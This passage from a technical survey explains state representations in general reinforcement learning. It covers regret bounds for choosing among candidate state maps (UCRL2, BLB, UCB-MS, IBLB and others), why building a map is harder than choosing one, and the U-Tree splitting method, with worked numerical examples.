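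where ε is now the permitted loss and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. With ten actions, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, this is about 2 × 10^10, compared with 6 × 10^34 before. For a million actions it is about 4 × 10^14, whereas the original bound has about 3.5 million digits.

Twenty billion states are still far too many to visit. Majeed and Hutter acknowledge that the bound is huge for any reasonable γ and ε. They ask whether the sixth power of 1/(1−γ) could be reduced to the third, which they say is the best achievable even with Markov states. They also suspect that one could construct an equally small map directly, without the binary decisions.

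### Learning when the states are not Markov

The bounds so far compare optimal policies and leave open whether an agent can learn them from experience. One answer concerns Q-learning, a widely used algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and doesn't model transitions. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r′ and reaching state s′, the agent updates one entry:

q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · q(s, a) + α · [ r′ + γ · max q(s′, a′) ]

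The step size α, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

The usual proof that Q-learning converges assumes an MDP. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* proves that it also converges when all histories mapped to the same state have the same optimal Q-values. The agent must still keep returning to every state and trying every action there, and the learning rate α must shrink at a suitable rate. Without the Markov property, the average update for a given state and action follows a different rule for each history, rather than a single rule as in an MDP. But each rule is a contraction that shrinks the distance to the same Q-values, so the order in which the histories arrive doesn't matter.

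One test used an environment with three states and two keys. In each state one key is right, and the chance that the environment accepts it equals the share of keys accepted so far, with a minimum of 1%, so the transition probabilities depend on the agent's entire past. Q-learning still found the correct values in results averaged over 50 runs. The example is contrived, since the rewards were chosen to exactly cancel the effect of the changing probabilities.

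The condition on Q-values is also necessary, because without it a table with one entry per state and action cannot hold the correct values. The condition fails in the corridor with hidden square numbers if the agent uses its latest observation as the state. Squares 2 and 4 look the same, but the goal is east of one and west of the other. The theorem does not cover how long learning takes, or Q-values that match only approximately.

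The standard guarantees for agents that do model transitions assume that each time the agent takes action a in state s, the outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution. Starre and colleagues found that merging states can break this assumption. In their example, a process has four states, but the agent sees only three because two are merged into a state A. Where the process goes after its first visit to A can affect which of the two hidden states it is in on the next visit, so the first outcome carries information about the second.

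Starre and colleagues repair the guarantees with inequalities for martingales, which allow each outcome to depend on earlier ones as long as the errors average out to zero given the past. Hutter had suggested the same tool in 2014 for analysing non-Markov states. They extend the guarantee for R-MAX, an algorithm that explores by assuming that whatever it hasn't tried enough gives the maximum reward. The agent comes close to the best policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of merged states. The remaining error depends on how well the states that were merged together match. The result requires those states to be approximately bisimilar, so it doesn't cover maps that merge states matching only in Q-values.

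### The ideal map depends on the answer

The map behind Hutter's bound assigns a state to each history by rounding the history's correct Q-values. An agent that could compute this map would already know the best action in every situation, so it would not need the states.

Hutter raises this objection himself. He replies that the theorem becomes useful when the agent has a rich set Φ of candidate maps, at least one of which comes close to representing the correct Q-values, and a learning method that favours such maps. The agent can then ignore whether the states are Markov. But it still has to recognise a good map, and it can't check the condition directly because it doesn't know the Q-values of any history. Solving the surrogate MDP doesn't show whether a map is good, because the solution satisfies its own Bellman equation perfectly even if φ puts every history into one state.

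Hutter therefore proposes comparing maps in pairs. Any two maps can be combined into a finer one that records both states. If the finer map's Q-values and best actions depend only on the state under one of the original maps, the other map adds nothing useful. With unlimited data and at least one exact map in Φ, an exhaustive search based on these comparisons would find an exact map with as few states as possible. Hutter only sketched a method for limited data. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* proposes a version for sets without an exact map, ranking maps by how close their Q-values are to those of the combined map, but doesn't prove that this ranking is always consistent.

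The comparison can detect only patterns in what the candidate maps jointly record. Suppose the agent in the betting game sees two coins, and heads wins if they match while tails wins if they don't. A map that remembers the first coin gives every bet a value of one half, as does a map that remembers nothing, so the comparison favours remembering nothing. If Φ also contains a map that remembers the second coin, combining the two maps reveals the pattern. Without that map, the agent has no evidence that it could win every bet.

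## How does an agent choose among representations it has been given?

Hutter's pairwise comparisons are guaranteed to find a good map only with unlimited data. In 2011 Maillard and colleagues asked how much reward an agent loses while learning which map to use. Their agent has J candidate maps and knows only that at least one of them is Markov. Code-length scores can also rank such a list, but the consistency theorem for those scores does not cover the reward lost during learning.

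### Regret and diameter

Let ρ* be the average reward per step of the best policy for the best Markov map in the list. The regret after T steps is the difference between what this policy would earn and what the agent has earned:

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. In the betting game where the agent sees a coin before betting on it, ρ* is 1. An agent that always guesses has a regret of about T/2. If it guesses for 300 rounds and then discovers that the coin matters, its regret stops growing at about 150. Whenever regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero.

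No agent can guarantee this if a single mistake can trap it, so the theory assumes that the agent can always get back to the states that matter. The diameter D measures how long that takes. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines the diameter of an MDP as the average number of steps the fastest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. In the corridor of four squares, with the numbers visible, that pair is the two ends, and D is about 3.6 rather than 3 because one move in ten goes the wrong way.

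### UCRL2, a learner for a single map

Jaksch and colleagues also designed UCRL2, the learner that most of the selection methods build on. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities of each state and action by counting, and puts a margin around each estimate that shrinks like 1/√n after n tries. Of the many MDPs that fit within these margins, UCRL2 picks the one with the highest achievable average reward and follows the best policy for it. It recalculates when it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. The agent earns a lot if the optimistic choice was right, and otherwise collects data where its estimates were too high.

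With S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), ignoring logarithms. If the error on the k-th try is 1/√k, the errors add up to about 2√n over n tries. If the agent spreads T steps evenly over all SA state-action pairs, the total is 2√(SAT). Misjudging where an action leads can lose the agent up to D in reward, since it may need D steps to get back to a good state. The margin of error for a probability distribution over S next states is also wider by a factor of √S. Multiplying these together gives DS√(AT), up to a constant. Jaksch and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee regret below the order of √(DSAT), so the growth with √T cannot be improved.

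### The Best Lower Bound algorithm

Maillard and colleagues' Best Lower Bound (BLB) agent works in stages, each twice as long as the last. In a stage of n steps, it uses the first n^(2/3) steps for exploration, divided equally among the J maps, and runs UCRL2 on each map as though its states were Markov. With five maps, the stage of 2^20 steps (about a million) begins with 2,064 steps on each map, less than 1% of the stage in total.

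The agent now has an average reward for every map. It subtracts a margin from each average to get a lower confidence bound on the reward it can obtain with that map. The margin is based on UCRL2's regret bound and is larger for maps with more states. The agent begins the rest of the stage with the map that has the highest lower bound, again using UCRL2. Once it has used the map for as long as it did during exploration, it starts checking whether the average reward since the switch still reaches the lower bound. If it doesn't, the agent drops the map until the end of the stage and switches to the one with the next-highest bound. If it runs out of maps, it makes them all available again.

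The agent never learns which map is Markov. A standard statistical test would require knowing what the alternative looks like, for example that the next state depends on the last two states instead of one, but here the wrong maps can behave in any way. The agent instead checks its rewards against a lower bound. While they stay above it, the agent loses little by keeping a wrong map, and if they fall below it, the agent switches to another map. It could spend its whole life on a map like Hutter's example with four observations, which is far from Markov but preserves every Q-value. The proof only has to show that the right map passes the check.

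BLB's regret is of order S√(AJ) · T^(2/3), again omitting logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states of the right map. The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing two losses. Exploring for n steps can lose up to n in reward. Each map gets n/J of these steps, so the agent knows that map's average reward only to within about √(J/n), and acting on that estimate for T steps can lose T√(J/n). With n = T^(2/3), the first loss is T^(2/3) and the second is √J times as much.

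The bound also contains a constant that can be as large as 2^D. The margin should depend on D, but the agent doesn't know D, so at time t it guesses that D is log₂ t + 1. Until this guess reaches D, the margin may be too narrow and the agent may drop the right map. If D is 30, the guess takes over 500 million steps to reach it. A guess of t^(1/4) would reach 30 after only 810,000 steps, but the regret bound would grow as T^(11/12).

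Once the guess is large enough, the margins are very conservative. For two maps with two states and two actions each, and a permitted failure probability of 10%, the published formula gives a margin above 1 for more than a quadrillion steps. Since no average reward can exceed 1, no map can fail the check before then.

### From T^(2/3) to √T, and a mistake in a proof

BLB gives every map the same amount of exploration, even those that look hopeless. *Optimal Regret Bounds for Selecting the State Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Maillard, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) applies UCRL2's optimism to the choice of map as well. Its algorithm, Optimistic Model Selection (OMS), calculates an optimistic average reward for every map, subtracts a penalty for complexity and uses the map with the highest result. OMS has a regret bound of order √T.

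After a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the average loss per step is 0.01 at the first rate and 0.001 at the second. At the first rate, the agent would need a billion steps to reach 0.001.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) identified a sign error in the proof for an earlier algorithm, REGAL.D, and a similar error in the proof for OMS. Both proofs multiply a loss per step by the length of a run, then replace the actual length with the maximum length. This is safe if the loss is positive. But if a run ends after 300 of at most 1,024 steps and the loss per step is −0.1, the total is −30, while the replacement gives about −102, which is too low to be an upper bound. Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the REGAL.D proof but did not succeed. The best established rate for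 choosing among maps therefore went back to T^(2/3).

In 2019 Ortner and Maillard, who had both worked on OMS, joined the three researchers who had found the error. Their paper, *Regret Bounds for Learning State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a √T bound for a simpler algorithm, UCB-MS. UCB-MS calculates an optimistic estimate of the average reward for each map, as UCRL2 would, and follows the policy with the highest estimate. It eliminates a map if the rewards fall short of the estimate by more than UCRL2's regret bound for a Markov map, so it is unlikely to eliminate a map that is Markov.

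The example with actions α and β from the previous section shows why the agent needs this check. The Markov map keeps the latest observation, and its best policy takes β after 0 and α after 1, which earns 1/3 per step. With data from random actions, the estimate of α's average reward under a map that merges the two observations is 0.375, which looks better, but always taking α earns only 1/6. The total shortfall from that estimate grows by about 0.21 per step, while the permitted total grows roughly with the square root of time, so the agent eventually eliminates the merged map.

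The proof, in outline, begins with the optimistic estimate for the Markov map, which is at least ρ* with high probability. The agent chooses the map with the highest estimate, so that estimate is also at least ρ*. The agent stops an episode if the rewards fall short of the estimate by more than the permitted amount, so in each episode they fall short of ρ* by no more than that amount, whichever map the agent is using. Adding up these shortfalls over all episodes gives a regret of order √T.

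UCB-MS also has to guess D, but it does so more efficiently than BLB. It starts with a guess of 1, and whenever it has eliminated every map, it doubles the guess and restarts with the full list. Five doublings are enough for a diameter of 30, and the constant of 2^D disappears.

All these results describe how regret grows, but their constants are too large to predict what an agent would lose in practice. In an MDP with two states, two actions and a diameter of 2, the published regret bound for UCRL2 alone is 1.3 million after a million steps (with a failure probability of 10%), although no agent can lose more than a million.

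### The cost of a long list

The table gives the bounds for J maps with S states each, without constants or logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret bound | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2, knowing the right map | DS√(AT) | Proved in 2010 |
| BLB | S√(AJ) · T^(2/3), plus up to 2^D | Proved in 2011 |
| OMS | DAS^(3/2) · √(JT) | Published in 2013, proof invalid |
| UCB-MS | DS√(AJT) | Proved in 2019 |

Not knowing which of J maps is right multiplies the regret bound for UCB-MS by √J. With 100 maps, the bound is ten times as large, and guaranteeing a given average loss takes 100 times as many steps. With BLB, it takes 1,000 times as many.

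It is unclear whether the dependence on J could be much weaker. If a forecaster sees after each round how every expert on a list would have done, its regret depends on the number of experts only through the logarithm. The agent sees only the consequences of its own actions, which may give it no information about a policy based on another map. Maillard and colleagues thought that a logarithmic dependence was plausible if information about one map could be used to evaluate the others, but that √J might be unavoidable if the maps' states have nothing in common. Ortner and colleagues knew of no lower bound that would resolve the question.

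*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers candidate models of how a visible state changes, rather than candidate definitions of the state. Because the models share the same state, every transition can count for or against each of them. At regular intervals the agent draws a model at random, favouring those with better scores, and follows that model's policy. The amount of random exploration that the theorem prescribes depends on the number of candidates, m, only through ln m.

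If the maps differ in size, the bound for UCB-MS contains √(Smax · SΣ) in place of S√J, where Smax is the number of states in the largest map and SΣ is the total over all maps. Adding one very large map to the list therefore worsens the guarantee even if the right map is small. Ortner and colleagues offer two partial remedies.

The first is to guess the size of the right map by doubling, as with D. This replaces Smax with the size of the right map, but adds a factor of about √A and, for maps of equal size, √S. The second is to avoid counting states separately when visiting some of them implies visiting others. Suppose one map has ten states and every other map merges some of them. There are 1,023 groups of the ten states, and each might be a state in some map. But an agent that has visited the ten original states has visited all the groups, so the effective number of states is ten.

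The NeurIPS reviewers of the UCB-MS paper (2019) accepted the result but questioned its practical value. The paper had no experiments, and one reviewer doubted that the algorithm would perform well with a large set of maps. The same reviewer asked why a designer facing a problem such as an Atari game would not simply try several representations and keep one that works. That is a fair question when trials don't count against the agent, but regret matters when the agent has only one run and every trial uses up part of it.

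### Learning how much an opponent remembers

*Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (Masoumian and Wright, 2024) applies model selection to a repeated game. The opponent's next move depends on the last m rounds, and the agent knows only an upper limit on m. In rock-paper-scissors, each round has nine possible outcomes, so remembering one round takes nine states and remembering four takes 6,561. If that limit is four, an agent that always remembers four rounds would have to learn what to do in all 6,561 states, even if the opponent's move depends only on the last round.

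The MRBEAR algorithm uses regret balancing. Each candidate memory length has its own learner, whose regret bound grows as the agent uses that learner. The agent always picks the learner with the lowest current bound, so the bounds grow at a similar pace. It drops a memory length if the average reward obtained with it, plus the permitted regret, is lower than what the agent has earned with a longer memory. This works because the candidates are nested, which means that if a memory of two rounds is enough, so is one of three.

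MRBEAR's regret bound depends on how many rounds the opponent actually remembers. Suppose the memory limit is four rounds and the opponent uses only one. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factors for how spread out the states are, MRBEAR's bound is about 700√T. UCB-MS also covers this game, and its bound is about 11,000√T, or 2,200√T for the version that guesses the size of the right map. If the opponent remembers two rounds, MRBEAR's bound rises to 19,000√T, and the plain version of UCB-MS has the better guarantee. MRBEAR also needs an upper limit c on how much the starting state can affect total reward. It takes at least c⁵ steps on each candidate before selection begins, which is 100,000 steps if c is 10. Masoumian and Wright prove that regret must grow exponentially with the opponent's memory, whatever algorithm the agent uses.

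Their base learner is Boone and Zhang's PMEVI (2024) rather than the older UCRL2. Its regret bound grows as √S, where S is the number of states, which is the best possible rate; UCRL2's grows as S. Ortner and colleagues designed UCB-MS to work with any optimistic learner that has a known regret bound, so a better learner should also improve selection. Experiments have also begun to appear on a related task, choosing among learners in deep reinforcement learning, where *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) tests methods of this family.

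### Infinite lists

Nguyen, Maillard and colleagues (2013), in *Competing with an Infinite Set of Models in Reinforcement Learning*, extended BLB to an infinite list of maps. Their agent, IBLB, considers only the first k² maps in its k-th stage, which lasts 2^k steps. After about a million steps, it is working with 400 maps. It also avoids guessing D by basing its margins on the difference between the best and worst state values in the optimistic MDP, which it can calculate.

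The regret is still of order T^(2/3), plus a term for the time before the agent first tries the right map. If that map is in position j, this term is at most about 2^√j. This bound is 1,024 steps for position 100 and about a billion for position 900.

The order of the list therefore matters a great deal. Nguyen and colleagues suggest favouring maps with short descriptions, much as AIXI favours short programs, but this helps only if the right map is very simple. If no description is the beginning of another, up to 1,024 maps can have descriptions of at most ten bits. An agent that goes through them in order of length may take 2^32 steps, over four billion, to reach a map that needs ten bits.

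### Choosing among complete environments

An agent could also choose among complete environments instead of maps. *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning* (Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag, 2013) studies a list of N such environments, one of which is the true one. The paper returns to discounted rewards and measures sample complexity, the number of steps at which the value of the agent's policy is more than ε below that of the best policy.

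The agent MERL looks for the policy for which two of the remaining environments predict the most different future rewards. If the predictions differ by more than ε/4, MERL follows that policy for a while and compares the reward it gets with both predictions. At least one of them must be wrong, and MERL eliminates an environment when its errors have added up to more than chance would explain. If no two predictions differ by more than ε/4, all the remaining environments give nearly the same value to any policy, so MERL can follow the best policy for any one of them. MERL doesn't count transitions, because histories don't repeat and the counts would be useless.

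With high probability, the number of bad steps is at most of order

N / (ε²(1−γ)³)

apart from logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do substantially better for every list of N environments. The growth with N matches that of UCB-MS with J, because a regret of √(JT) corresponds to an average loss of ε after J/ε² steps.

Unlike an environment on such a list, however, a map represents infinitely many MDPs, because it leaves the transition probabilities open. To cover all MDPs with S states, MERL would need a number of environments that grows exponentially with S. Learners designed for MDPs avoid this because they can use each observed transition to learn about a large share of the candidates at once. MERL is also slow, since its planning takes time exponential in the horizon even when the probabilities are easy to compute.

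Lattimore and colleagues extend the result to infinite classes that a finite number of representative environments can cover to any required accuracy. The class of all computable environments, which AIXI uses, is not one of these, and they show that no agent can have a single finite bound on its number of bad steps across that whole class. Sunehag and Hutter's earlier paper, *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012), proved that optimistic agents eventually become optimal in finite and coverable classes, but bounded the number of bad steps only for environments without randomness.

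### When several representations are correct

Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2021) show in *Reinforcement Learning in Linear MDPs* that correct representations can differ greatly in how much exploration they require. The discussion so far has treated correct maps of the same size as equally good. In the paper's setting, a representation describes each state and action by a list of d numbers, or features. Expected rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features, and the agent has to learn the weights. It acts in episodes of fixed length and starts afresh after each one.

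Suppose there are two weights, and the best action in one state reveals the first while the best action in another reveals the second. An agent that acts optimally then keeps learning about both. It can work out how bad the other actions are without trying them, so it can eventually stop exploring permanently, and its total regret stays within a fixed limit however long it runs. If the best actions reveal only the first weight, the agent has to keep trying inferior actions to learn the second.

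The favourable condition, which Papini and colleagues call UNISOFT, requires that the features the agent sees while acting optimally cover every direction in the space of features it could reach. They prove that an algorithm that also learns efficiently under different rewards cannot have bounded regret without this condition. Their selection algorithm, LSVI-LEADER, does as well as it would with the best representation on the list, even though that representation isn't identified in advance. It can use a different representation for each stage, state and action, so its regret can stay bounded if a combination of representations meets the condition, even when no single one does.

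### When no map on the list is Markov

UCB-MS needs a Markov map on its list even while it is using a different map. Without one, the agent's highest estimate is not guaranteed to be at least ρ*, and the agent may eliminate every map on the list.

Ortner, Maillard and Ryabko (2014), in *Selecting Near-Optimal Approximate State Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, consider lists whose maps are only approximately Markov. They suppose that a true Markov map exists but is not on the list. Roughly, a map on the list has error ε if it merges only histories whose expected rewards and next-state probabilities, under the true map, differ by less than about ε. The best average reward calculated from such a map is wrong by at most ε(D + 1). For any ε and any D between 2 and 4/ε, they construct a case in which it is wrong by more than εD/56. With ε = 0.01 and D = 20, the upper limit is 0.21 per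 step and the error in their example is 0.006. A policy based on the approximate map can lose a similar amount of reward on every step, so its regret can grow in proportion to T.

Their algorithm isn't given the error of any map, so it starts with a small estimate for each. When the rewards fall short, it doubles the map's estimate instead of eliminating the map. They gave a regret bound with one term of order εDT and another of order √T, but the proof builds on the faulty one from 2013, so the bound is unproven. Ortner and colleagues expected that the approach behind UCB-MS could be adapted to approximate maps, but did not work out the details.

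A more ambitious aim would be to match the best policy that any map on the list allows, however far the maps are from being Markov. Maillard and colleagues thought this difficult without further assumptions. One obstacle is that counts collected under one policy can be misleading about another, as they are for α and β. The agent could instead try each policy separately, but a map with ten states and four actions has over a million policies. Each trial would also have to be long, because the effects of earlier actions may take time to wear off.

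The maps that looked most promising in the previous section preserve every Q-value but are not even approximately Markov. None of these regret bounds applies when an agent must find such a map on a list that contains no Markov map.

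## Why is building a representation harder than choosing one?

Every agent in the previous section is given its maps. BLB and UCB-MS can drop maps from their list and bring them back, but neither can create a new one. Maillard and colleagues distinguished choosing a map from building one in 2011, and cited Hutter's 2009 paper for the idea of building one. Hutter thought that proposing maps was the hardest part, and he ended that paper by listing how to generate maps cleverly and how to search cleverly for the best one as separate open problems.

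Hutter doesn't always distinguish building a representation from choosing one. In 2014 he described feature reinforcement learning as starting with a class of maps and selecting the most appropriate one, which sounds like choosing from a very long list. He expected any efficient search through such a class to be heuristic or to need strong assumptions. Neither he nor Maillard and colleagues proved that building is harder. Several arguments support the claim, but some are much stronger than others.

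### A good map has to be on the list

Maillard and colleagues assumed that the list contains a Markov map, and called this assumption crucial. They expected that extending the list from finite to countably infinite would be straightforward, but thought that uncountable families, such as maps with real-valued parameters, would require heavy assumptions.

An agent with a bad list of maps may not find out that the list is the problem. When UCB-MS runs out of maps, it starts again with the same ones and a higher guess of the diameter, so it can't find a good map if the list has none. Lists of approximate maps, which Ortner and colleagues studied in 2014, have the same limitation, because somebody still has to put a close approximation on the list.

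Nguyen and colleagues worked out how much the quality of the map generator matters for their agent IBLB. The agent can take its maps from a generator, and it uses k² of them in its k-th stage, which lasts 2^k steps. If each generated map has a 1 in 100 chance of being Markov, IBLB needs 299 maps for a 95% chance of having at least one Markov map. It first has that many in its 18th stage, which begins after about 262,000 steps. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it needs 2,995 maps, which it doesn't have until its 55th stage, after 3.6 × 10^16 steps. The theorem takes the generator as given, so it doesn't address how to design a good one, which is the problem of building a representation.

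### How many maps there are

Even simple families of maps are enormous. Nguyen and colleagues count the context trees that look back alternately at observations and actions. Let K(d) be the number of trees of depth at most d, with |O| observations and |A| actions. Then

K(d + 2) = ( K(d)^|A| + 1 )^|O| + 1, with K(0) = 1

The outer "+ 1" counts the tree that stops at the root. Every other tree has a branch for each possible latest observation. Each branch either stops or splits again by the action that preceded the observation, and any tree of depth d can follow each action.

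The table gives the count J for two observations and two actions. The last column shows how many steps T must pass before BLB's regret bound, simplified to √J · T^(2/3), falls below T. Until then the bound is useless, since no agent's regret over T steps can exceed T.

| Depth | Cycles covered | Trees (J) | √J | Steps until the bound is informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.2 | 11 |
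| 4 | 2 | 677 | 26 | 17,600 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.1 × 10^11 | 458,000 | 10^17 |
| 8 | 4 | 1.9 × 10^45 | 4.4 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^67 |

The bound for UCB-MS, by Ortner and colleagues, grows with √(JT), so it becomes informative after about J steps. At depth 6, that is still about 200 billion steps. Both calculations leave out all other factors, most of which would make the figures larger.

These numbers show that the guarantee is weak, not that the problem is hard. All the trees of depth 6 are coarser versions of one full tree with 64 leaves. If any of them is Markov, the full tree preserves every Q-value, because it never merges two histories that the Markov tree keeps apart. An agent could use the full tree from the start and learn 128 Q-values by Q-learning, which Majeed's thesis proved converges under this condition. Context tree weighting averages exactly over all the trees in a similar family, with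 little computation per step.

The bound is so poor because it treats the maps as unrelated. Maillard and colleagues thought it plausible that a logarithm could replace √J for related maps, which would reduce the factor at depth 6 from 458,000 to about 26.

*FLAMBE* (2020) gives another example of structure making up for size. It studies environments whose transition probabilities are weighted sums of a few unknown features. Given a subroutine for certain optimisation problems, its algorithm learns these features from an amount of experience that grows only polynomially with the number of features, the number of actions and the episode length. That amount grows with the 22nd power of the episode length, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

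The full tree is no longer practical when the agent needs a longer memory. Its number of leaves quadruples with each added cycle of memory, reaching about a trillion at 20 cycles. The agent then has to find out which distinctions matter.

### Every map satisfies its own equations

As Hutter pointed out, an agent can't tell whether its map is good by solving the surrogate MDP, because every map satisfies its own Bellman equations. In the betting game where the agent sees the winning side first, under a map with a single state, each bet wins half the time. With γ = 0.9, both Q-values are then 5, and the Bellman equation holds because 5 = 0.5 + 0.9 × 5. A map with one state for each side of the coin gives the right bet a Q-value of 10 and the wrong one 9. The equations hold again, since 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10 and 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10.

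The rewards don't reveal the single-state map's flaw either, because the agent expects to win half its bets and does. The reward checks in BLB and UCB-MS detect maps that lead to overestimates, but not a map whose estimates are low and accurate. Missing such a map does no harm when the agent is choosing from a list that contains the two-state map, because the two-state map has a higher estimate and the agent will try it. An agent that has built only the single-state map has nothing to compare it with.

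Prediction errors are more informative. Under the criterion of Daswani and colleagues, the single state has a large error in this game. But it would have the same error if the winning side were truly random, in which case no map could do better. The agent can infer from the error that it can't explain something, but not whether an explanation exists. To find out, it has to test a particular refinement of its map, which again requires candidates.

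Testing small changes to a map may not be enough to find a good one. Hutter suggests splitting one state in two, or merging two, as the natural smallest change. Suppose the agent sees 20 coins before each bet, and a bet on heads wins if the number of heads among three particular coins is odd. A map that keeps only one or two of the coins doesn't help predict which bet will win, so adding one coin at a time gives no sign of progress until all three are included. The search has to find the right three among 1,140 possible sets. If the rule involves ten coins, there are 184,756 sets. A map that keeps all 20 coins would need more than a million states.

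A learner that assumed a rule of this kind could solve the problem easily. Each bet gives it one linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and a few dozen bets are enough to identify the relevant coins. The task is hard for the stepwise search because it has no information about what kind of feature to look for.

### The map affects the data

The arguments so far take the history as given. But the agent uses its map to choose actions, and those actions determine what it will observe. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* (2021) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because learning a useful representation requires varied data, while exploring efficiently requires a representation that can tell new situations from familiar ones. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) describes the same dependence and says it makes practical algorithms difficult to design and analyse.

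For example, a lock might open after the right sequence of 30 moves, each left or right. A correct move produces a click, and a wrong move produces silence and resets the lock. Opening it gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward.

One map counts the clicks since the last silence, which gives 30 states. An agent with this map can explore systematically by going to a state where it hasn't tried both moves and making an untried one. If it makes the wrong move first after k clicks, it has to repeat the k correct moves before it can make the right one. Finding the right move after k clicks therefore takes at most k + 2 moves, which adds up to at most 495 for k from 0 to 29.

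An agent with a single state can track only how often left and right have been rewarded. Neither has been rewarded yet, so the agent can do no better than move at random, and it will need about 2.1 billion moves on average to get its first reward.

The second agent has no reason to adopt the first agent's map. Until the lock opens, every reward in its history is 0. A single state predicts those rewards perfectly with the fewest parameters, so it gets the best result on every reward-based score described earlier. The agent keeps the single state, continues to move at random and receives more rewards of 0. The first practical version of ΦMDP, by Nguyen and colleagues, takes 5,000 random actions before it looks for a map, and the chance that these would open the lock is about two in a million.

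Choosing from a list avoids this problem. If the click-counting map is on the list, BLB will spend part of every stage exploring with it, whatever the data have shown so far. The agent therefore explores as if the clicks mattered before it has evidence that they do.

A builder can also escape if it scores its maps on how well they predict both clicks and rewards. In 5,000 random moves, the agent gets seven clicks in a row about 20 times, which is enough to learn the first few moves of the sequence. It can use these to get further, extend the map there and repeat the process. *Reinforcement Learning with Prototypical Representations* likewise begins with exploration and representation learning that aren't tied to any task. But the agent now has to model observations even when they don't matter for reward, which Hutter had designed his score to avoid.

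The lock is therefore hard for agents that judge maps by reward alone. It doesn't show that every builder must fail.

### Choosing from all computable maps

One can object that building a map is a form of choosing one. An agent can use a map only if it can compute it, so every usable map is a program, and one can list all programs in order of length. Building a map then means picking a program from this list, with a preference for short ones, as in Solomonoff's prior. Hutter wrote in 2009 that searching through all computable functions rules nothing out, and named variants of Levin search, genetic programming and recurrent neural networks as the main ways to do it.

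IBLB comes close to turning this idea into a theorem, because its regret bound covers infinite lists. Nguyen and colleagues also describe a version that draws maps at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^−CL(φ), where CL(φ) is the length of the map's description in bits. On this view, building a representation takes more time and data than choosing one but is the same kind of problem.

For a learner with unlimited resources, the objection is mostly right. The complete list contains the map that counts clicks and the one that checks whether the number of heads is odd, and both are short programs. It also contains a good map for every computable environment, because some program simulates the environment and computes a map of rounded Q-values like Hutter's. That program is only a fixed amount longer than the environment's description. IBLB also explores with each map in turn, so it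 avoids the circular dependence between map and data.

Even then, IBLB's regret bound requires a Markov map with finitely many states, which some environments don't have. In Majeed's example with two keys, the chance of success can take infinitely many values. The list still contains a map that rounds the Q-values, but the bound doesn't cover it. So the assumption that a good map is on the list becomes an assumption that the environment has a finite-state Markov map.

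Another gap is that some programs never finish, and no general test can identify them all. Levin search deals with this by running all programs side by side, halving a program's share of the time for each additional bit of length, and stopping when one produces a solution that passes a check. However, no quick check exists for a map. An agent can calculate a score such as Hutter's from its history, but even if the score is good, a better map may exist or the history may lack the decisive experience.

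An agent with unlimited computation also has little need for a map, since it could average over environments directly, as AIXI does. Maps still have one advantage, because IBLB has a regret bound in environments where AIXI may stop exploring too early. But the main purpose of states is to make learning feasible for an agent with limited time and data, and the reduction is extremely demanding for such an agent.

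A map with a description of b bits can be as late as position 2^b in the list, so IBLB may take about 2^√(2^b) steps to reach it on its usual schedule. Nguyen and colleagues note that the agent could add maps faster. If it considers T^(1/3) maps by time T, it reaches position j after about j³ steps, but its regret grows as T^(5/6) instead of T^(2/3).

| Length of description | Last possible position | Steps with k² maps in stage k | Steps with T^(1/3) maps |
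|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 2^32 | 2^30 |
| 20 bits | about a million | 2^1,024 | 2^60 |
| 30 bits | about a billion | 2^32,768 | 2^90 |

Twenty bits are barely enough to describe a context tree with ten leaves, which needs one bit for each of its 19 nodes. Even on the faster schedule, an agent that acts 1,000 times per second could take over 36 million years to reach a 20-bit description, and each additional bit multiplies the time by eight. These figures are upper bounds for one algorithm, so they don't prove that every builder must take this long.

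Suppose the right map is among the million with descriptions of up to 20 bits, and a designer narrows these down to a short list of 100. The short list supplies about 13 bits of information and, on the faster schedule, reduces the worst case from 10^18 steps to a million. Without a designer, a builder has to get those bits from its own history, using what it has observed to decide which maps to try next.

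## Which methods search for a representation, and how well have they worked?

Without a list of maps, an agent must decide from its own history which map to try next. Most tested methods start with a coarse map and refine it in small steps, keeping a step if it passes a statistical test or improves a score. Others select from a large set of features that people have written. In every case, a person still decides what kinds of distinctions the map may make.

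### U-Tree splits states one at a time

U-Tree, which Andrew McCallum presented in 1996, begins with a context tree that puts all histories into one state. To test whether to split a leaf by one more symbol of the history, such as the observation before last, it sorts past visits to the leaf by that symbol and compares how well each action turned out in each group. According to Yang-Zhao and colleagues, it splits the leaf if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds a significant difference in the Q-values. This test measures the largest gap between two groups in the share of values at or below any given level.

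In the betting game where the agent sees the winning side first, suppose it has bet on heads 20 times after seeing heads and won every time, and 20 times after seeing tails and lost every time. The share of losses is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, a gap of 1. With groups of this size, a gap of about 0.43 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so U-Tree adds the coin to its state. Hutter's original cost function gets this game wrong because it also counts the length of the coin's description.

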